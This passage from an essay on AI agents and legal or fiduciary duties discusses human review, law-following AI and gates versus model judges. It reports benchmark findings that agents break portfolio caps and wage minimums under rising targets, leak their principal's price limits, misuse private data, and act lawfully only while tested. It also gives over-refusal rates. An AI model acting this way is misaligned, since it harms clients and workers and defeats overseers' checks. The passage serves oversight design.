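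A strict test for referral can bring back the original problem. Chaney complains that the government's fix for aged care applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect". An assessor who thinks a result is probably one level too low may not be able to meet that test, in which case the algorithm's answer will stand.

Referral also addresses inflexibility better than it addresses the question of who decides. If the statute gives the choice to an official, someone with authority must still decide the 9,500 routine applications, unless a provision such as section 6A lets a program do it. The official can apply a policy to them quickly but must be open to departing from it.

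### Human review with room to disagree

Adding a person at the end of an automated process doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises discretion. If a system proposes 2,000 debt recovery orders a day and one official approves them all in seven hours, each order gets about 13 seconds. The official could spot a missing name in that time, but could hardly consider whether the debtor should keep the money. To spend ten minutes on each order, the agency would need 48 officials working the same hours.

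Even with enough time, people tend to accept what a computer recommends. The NSW Ombudsman warns of complacency and "creeping control", and tells agencies that the administrator must engage in an active mental process. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green also objects that a nominal reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable.

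Whether officials exercise their own judgment depends partly on how the agency designs the review. Officials can read the applicant's own words and note a provisional view before they see the system's recommendation. The agency can also plant test cases with wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the officials catch, as long as no test case can lead to a real order. If officials approve all 5,000 real recommendations in a month and miss 15 of 20 planted errors, their approval adds very little. A high rate of disagreement isn't a good target, because officials could reach it by rejecting recommendations at random.

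Software can check that the reviewer had authority, opened the applicant's letter and had no more than, say, 40 cases that day. It can also block an order until the reviewer has recorded a reason. These checks cannot establish that the reviewer thought about the case, but they can prevent conditions that would make doing so impossible.

The reviewer also needs the power to change the result. Australia's aged-care assessors had interviewed the people concerned and, unlike most reviewers of automated decisions, could recognise when a result was clinically wrong, but the law did not let them correct it.

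## Legal standards given to the model in words

For every gate described so far, someone must first turn the law into conditions. A language model can read a statute, a trust deed or an applicant's letter as it stands, so an institution could skip that step for some duties. The institution could put the legal text in the model's instructions, or tell the model to act as a prudent trustee would, and leave it to work out what that means in each case.

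### The case for law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for a general version of this approach. They want AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, to refuse illegal orders even from the people they work for. They worry about the "AI henchman", an agent that serves its principal loyally and breaks the law whenever the benefit seems worth the risk of getting caught.

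O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison. If a human warden deliberately stops a prisoner's prescribed treatment, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and stops the treatment by deceiving the medical staff, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the system is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the staff acted innocently, and the state may be immune. Since the threat of a lawsuit would prevent very little in such cases, they want the law to bar AI systems from such roles unless the systems reliably obey the law.

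O'Keefe and colleagues reject the older approach of hard-coding, in which programmers translate a few legal rules into code before the system starts work. They think it rests on outdated assumptions about what computers can read. A model can find the applicable law, reason about it, notice when it changes and ask a lawyer about hard cases. The test results they had were mixed. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. They were counting on improvement, and models have improved a great deal since.

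The same improvement has made code much easier to write, so it doesn't show which method is better. In the tax experiment described earlier, GPT-6 was far more accurate when it wrote a program than when it worked out the tax directly. Reading the law in words looks more promising for duties that nobody can write as a program.

O'Keefe and colleagues would not require AI agents to obey every minor law, and they accept that an agent might sometimes do something that could turn out to be illegal. They are unsure when private companies should have to use law-following agents. They would also have the law impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for this, such as Spanish investment funds, which are not legal persons but can be sued or fined in their own name. An AI agent could likewise have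 a pool of money set aside for fines.

Kolt and colleagues treat law-following as part of a wider field, legal alignment. A designer can use the content of the law as a target for the system's behaviour, use lawyers' methods to interpret unclear instructions, or copy legal structures such as the fiduciary relationship. They describe legal compliance as a lower bound, since a system can obey every law and still treat people badly. They also point out that someone has to decide whose law applies. An instruction to "follow the law" does not settle this if a London bank's agent runs on servers in Ireland and deals with a customer in Texas.

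### Objections

"Following the law" can mean following its wording or its purpose. A model trained to satisfy the wording may settle on the nearest plan it doesn't forbid, as the charity's agent could by splitting one invoice into two. A model that follows the purpose has to judge what the rule is for. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values partly because legislatures make law publicly, whereas an AI company chooses its model's values itself. Hernandez Delgado argues that judging a rule's purpose brings back the disagreements about values that law was supposed to avoid. This objection is fair, but decided cases and the terms of a trust narrow the disagreement considerably. A trustee's model has to work out what a particular trust is for, which is easier than working out what is good.

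O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent relying on its own reading of the law may reach conclusions no court would accept. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but some predictions would have to be excluded, such as a prediction that a judge would rule an act lawful in return for a bribe. Courts also never consider many of the rules that bind governments. If every law-following agent relied on the courts' interpretation, a single district judge might change the behaviour of all of them at once.

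The hardest problem is training a model to obey the law, because a model can describe the law accurately and still break it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods don't strongly guarantee obedience. Hernandez Delgado adds that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to expect law to be easier to instil than any other set of values. He also warns of "performative compliance", in which a model behaves lawfully during tests and differently once supervision weakens. In experiments, some models have already detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour to pass.

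### An early test on fiduciary cases

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, imagines a client who tells an AI adviser to maximise her wealth at retirement, and the adviser takes enormous risks. When she asks it instead to maximise her chance of a comfortable minimum, it buys assets that are worth a fortune on paper but whose price would collapse if she sold them. Nay proposes adding the words "and serve as a fiduciary to me", which bring in the law already developed on how an adviser should behave. This can help only if the model understands the standard, so Nay tested several models on it.

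The test began with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most, and had a language model break each one into steps. Every step described the situation, what the fiduciary did, and whether the court viewed the action positively or negatively. After the model filtered out cases it classified as unsuitable, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each. In separate prompts, Nay then gave a model the situation and the action and asked it to predict the court's view.

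| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model was more confident |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | It gave no confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 78% | 81% |

Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. A model could score lower because it could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct.

The improvement in two years was striking, but the test was weak. The best-performing model, text-davinci-003, had also produced the labels, and nobody had yet checked them by hand. Some of the questions gave away the answer. In one step from a case about a bank's pension plan, the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", so the model didn't have to judge whether a particular amount of monitoring was enough, as a real trustee must. Several steps also recorded what the plaintiffs alleged rather than what a court found.

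### Knowing the law and obeying it

Newer tests cover both what models know about legal standards and what they do when they have a task to finish, and the results on knowledge conflict. Eric Posner, a law professor, has compared AI "judges" with human ones in several experiments that test whether a decision-maker follows the rules strictly or responds to fairness and sympathy (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). In one experiment on a technical question of jurisdiction, GPT applied the law consistently whether the law was a rule or a standard, while human judges made errors under both. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts this work with a paper by Jonathan Choi whose title calls off-the-shelf models "unreliable judges". *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on fiduciary questions in finance, and all of them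 fell short.

Consistency on a technical question is useful, but it is little evidence of how well a judge applies a duty that depends on the circumstances. A judge who never responds to sympathy might be poor at deciding whether a trustee treated a widow fairly, even if they are excellent at deciding questions of jurisdiction.

Models follow the law less reliably when it conflicts with their task. *ScrapeBench* (2026) asked agents to collect data from websites that prohibited automated collection, either in their terms of service or in a file that scrapers are supposed to read first. Under neutral instructions, the agents obeyed the prohibitions less than 5% of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also reports that agents tend to put the task ahead of the law.

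The most relevant of these tests for fiduciaries is *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which turns five duties from agency law, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within actual authority, into fixed checks on the record of each negotiation. Seventeen open-weight models bargained over things like refunds, bills and deposits in 1,764 scenarios. Individual models succeeded without breaching the main duties in 6% to 75% of scenarios. Simple rule-based agents did so in 92%, which shows that the task was possible, though real negotiations are less predictable.

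Across all the models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty. Agents commonly told the other side the most their principal would pay or the least their principal would accept. In Liu's simulations, one such sentence wiped out everything the agent would otherwise have gained. The resulting price is still within the principal's limit, so a gate that checked only the price would pass it. A gate could search outgoing messages for the figure, but it would probably miss a hint such as "my client is quite flexible".

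Giving the model the rules greatly improves its compliance. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden actions in 98.5% of risky cases when it had no policy, and in 14.8% when the policy was in its instructions. With the policy, it also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which covers six areas of EU law, found that supplying the regulation's text improved compliance but did not guarantee it.

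### EconSafeBench

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, November 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, which tests whether agents respect legal and ethical limits while pursuing financial targets. It has 828 cases in five settings: managing a portfolio, quoting prices as a market maker, giving financial advice and credit, setting pay, and running an online platform. The four types of violation are breaking a numeric rule, deceiving people, discriminating, and misusing private data.

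The same decision appears under three kinds of pressure: a performance target alone, an explicit request from the user to break the limit, or pressure to break it from someone else, such as a manager or client. The agents act through tools that place trades or set wages, and the scores count only cases in which the agent acted.

All eight models committed violations. GLM-5 had the lowest overall rate at 8.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 10.7%. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max had rates between 24.2% and 28.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had a rate of 40.6%. Several of the models' developers have since released newer models, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may do better.

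Rates differ greatly between limits, which the overall rates don't show. The table compares two numeric limits: a legal minimum wage and a cap on how much of a fund may go into one risky asset.

| Model | Broke the cap with only a return target | Broke the cap when asked to | Paid below the minimum with only a cost target | Paid below the minimum when asked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
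| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

No model broke the portfolio cap when the user asked it to, but GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B nearly always broke it when they had only a target to meet. Ling and colleagues emphasise this result because most safety tests look for harmful requests, and the target-only cases contain none. In the wage cases, by contrast, GPT-5.4-mini never underpaid anyone to meet a cost target, but did so 96% of the time when asked, even though the prompt stated the legal minimum. An institution therefore can't assume that a model which resists one kind of pressure will resist another, and should test each limit under all three kinds of pressure.

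Each figure for the cap seems to rest on about 16 cases, run three times each, because the portfolio cases make up 12% of the total and cover two kinds of violation. GLM-5's 57% violation rate excludes the 71% of cases in which it took no action. Counting those cases as compliant would lower the rate to 17%.

Ling and colleagues detected these breaches by comparing the number in the agent's tool call with the limit. A gate could have prevented all of them by making the same comparison before the call took effect. It would have prevented much less of the misuse of private data, for which even GLM-5 had a violation rate of 41.7%.

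### When the target keeps rising

A single case can't show whether an agent will keep obeying a limit over months of work, so Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier periods. The performance target rose after every ten periods. Control agents did the same work with the target fixed at its initial level.

In the portfolio setting, every model stayed within the cap for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what any lawful trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5% and was 84% in the last ten periods. GPT-5.4, which had broken the cap in only 2% of the single cases, broke it in every decision after the target rose. The control agents never broke the cap, so the rising target caused the violations.

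Pay followed a similar pattern, but later. In the last ten periods, the cost target implied a monthly wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 still paid at least the minimum. The other five models paid less than the minimum at least once, and Qwen3-Max did so every time.

Most of the models went from perfect compliance to almost none as soon as the target became impossible, so watching for a gradual rise in violations would have given no warning. It is better to check the target before giving it to the agent. A fund shouldn't tell its agent to earn 9% if no portfolio within the fund's limits could plausibly return that much. The agent also needs an easy way to report that it can't meet a target lawfully.

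### Language models as judges of conduct

When a duty sets no numerical limit, an institution can have a model judge whether the agent's recorded actions fit a description of the duty, such as "the report must give investors a fair picture of the fund's performance".

EconSafeBench used a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, for three kinds of violation that depend on language or context. One is euphemistic understatement, such as a monthly report that leads with the fund's best holding when the fund as a whole has done badly. Ling and colleagues chose a judge from a different family than the models they tested, because model judges tend to favour their own family's output.

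To check the judge, two people labelled 92 decisions without seeing its verdicts and then settled their differences. The judge agreed with their final labels on 89.1% of the decisions, which sounds better than it is, because two raters can agree often by luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose the judge and the people each find 80% of the decisions acceptable. If both assigned their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of them. With that figure for chance,

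κ = (0.891 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.66

which is the value Ling and colleagues report. The judge achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. The two people, before they settled their differences, had a kappa of 0.91.

The judge's errors were also concentrated in decisions about euphemistic understatement, where it tended to miss violations. Its 89.1% agreement on 92 decisions means ten disagreements, and eight of them were among the 35 decisions of this type. A fund that relied on the judge to check reports to investors would let through some misleading ones, and could not see this weakness from the overall agreement rate.

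An institution that wants to use a model judge should therefore have lawyers label a sample of its own cases, then count missed violations and false alarms separately for each duty. It should repeat this when either model changes, since the choice of judge alone greatly changed the results of the sponsored-flight experiment. Even perfect agreement would only show that the model judge's verdicts match the lawyers' interpretation of the duty, and a court might interpret it differently.

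Having a model review each action before it is taken gives moderate protection. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed proposed actions and let through 10.5% of the forbidden ones, while blocking 5.2% of legitimate requests. A guard model trained for the purpose let through slightly fewer forbidden actions (8.2%) but blocked more legitimate requests (7.5%).

### Words and code compared

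A standard written in words can cover situations that nobody foresaw. The college's five coded terms did not link a fund's withdrawal limit to the money needed for a laboratory, but a model told to invest prudently might have made the connection. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that rules in ordinary language can never fully specify what to do, which is why lawyers also reason from decided cases. An institution could give its model examples along with the standard, such as three investments its committee rejected and the reasons.

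A rule given in words doesn't supply the facts needed to apply it, either. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gave agents an organisation's general rules but withheld facts about the particular people and files involved. Violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases, a large improvement but still far too many. To follow a rule against paying a director's relatives, a model needs data identifying those relatives, just as a gate does.

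Once a program has been chosen, code is more consistent than a worded rule because the program treats identical cases identically. Different programmers may still encode the same law differently. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated simple speed limits, and their programs issued noticeably different tickets from the same driving data. A worded rule can have different effects on different models. In *SOCpilot* (2026), which tested models that plan responses to computer security incidents, adding the same policy text slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 and greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that changes its model therefore can't assume that the same instructions will still work.

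The two methods can produce different kinds of explanation. A gate can show that a payment would have taken January's total to £20,700. That figure is exact, but a disappointed supplier can't learn from it why the limit is sensible. A model can produce a plain-language explanation of why a fee seems unreasonable, which is closer to the reasons that courts and beneficiaries expect. Kolt and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect what produced its answer. A reviewer can still check whether the stated reasons are sound and the file supports them, but shouldn't treat them as a record of how the decision was made.

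When a model is under pressure to meet a target, it has to weigh a limit stated in words against its other instructions, including the target. EconSafeBench shows that this can go badly wrong. A coded check that compares two numbers gives the same result however high the target is, but an agent under pressure may find an action that the code's conditions don't cover, such as splitting an invoice. A model judge that reads two months of payments together has a fair chance of noticing the split.

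### Using both

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends fixed enforcement for any policy that someone can define concretely, and model-based enforcement for fuzzy ones. It calls a concrete limit that appears only in the prompt a "Pretty Please" policy. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a check can give a guarantee only if the agent cannot skip it.

Suppose the charity's agent proposes to pay £1,200 for a Christmas dinner at the winter shelter. The gate confirms that the caterer is an approved supplier and that the payment is within both limits. Whether the dinner is a proper use of the money depends on what the donors gave it for. A model uses the original appeal, in which the charity asked for help to "keep people safe and warm", to classify the dinner as clearly covered, clearly not covered or doubtful. The software pays only if every fixed condition holds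 and the model classifies the dinner as clearly covered; otherwise the treasurer decides.

In this arrangement the model can stop a payment but can't authorise one the fixed conditions forbid. If it misreads the appeal, the charity may spend £1,200 on the wrong thing, but it won't exceed its monthly limit. This protection disappears if the model also supplies the facts the gate relies on. For example, a bank might have a model decide whether the builders' merchant and the haulage firm count as one borrower. If the model wrongly treats them as separate, the gate will apply the lending limit to each firm and approve an unlawful loan. The log should record which facts came from a model, and a person should confirm any that could change the result of a fixed test.

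The evidence for fixed gates within this design is fairly good. In *SOCpilot*, all the violations involved steps that needed approval, and a fixed check removed them without reducing how much of the task the models completed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a gate can also raise the success rate, because some forbidden actions damage records in ways the agent can't repair.

*NOMOS* (2026) compared a fixed gate with a model that checked each proposed change against the same written policies. Agents completed about as many tasks under either, though the test was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The gate took about 3 microseconds per decision. The model needed 347 calls over 250 simulated tasks and made the average task 74% slower. Results fell well below the gate's when the researchers switched to a model that could run on an institution's own computers, which a bank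 would need if it can't send customer records to an outside company.

There is less evidence that a model can apply the legal standards it is given in words. These experiments mostly used policies already written as definite rules, such as which steps need approval. None tested whether a model can recognise an imprudent investment or a payment outside a donor's wishes well enough for an institution to rely on it. A charity could test this by having the model assess payments alongside its treasurer for a few months, with no power to release them, and comparing their answers on doubtful payments.
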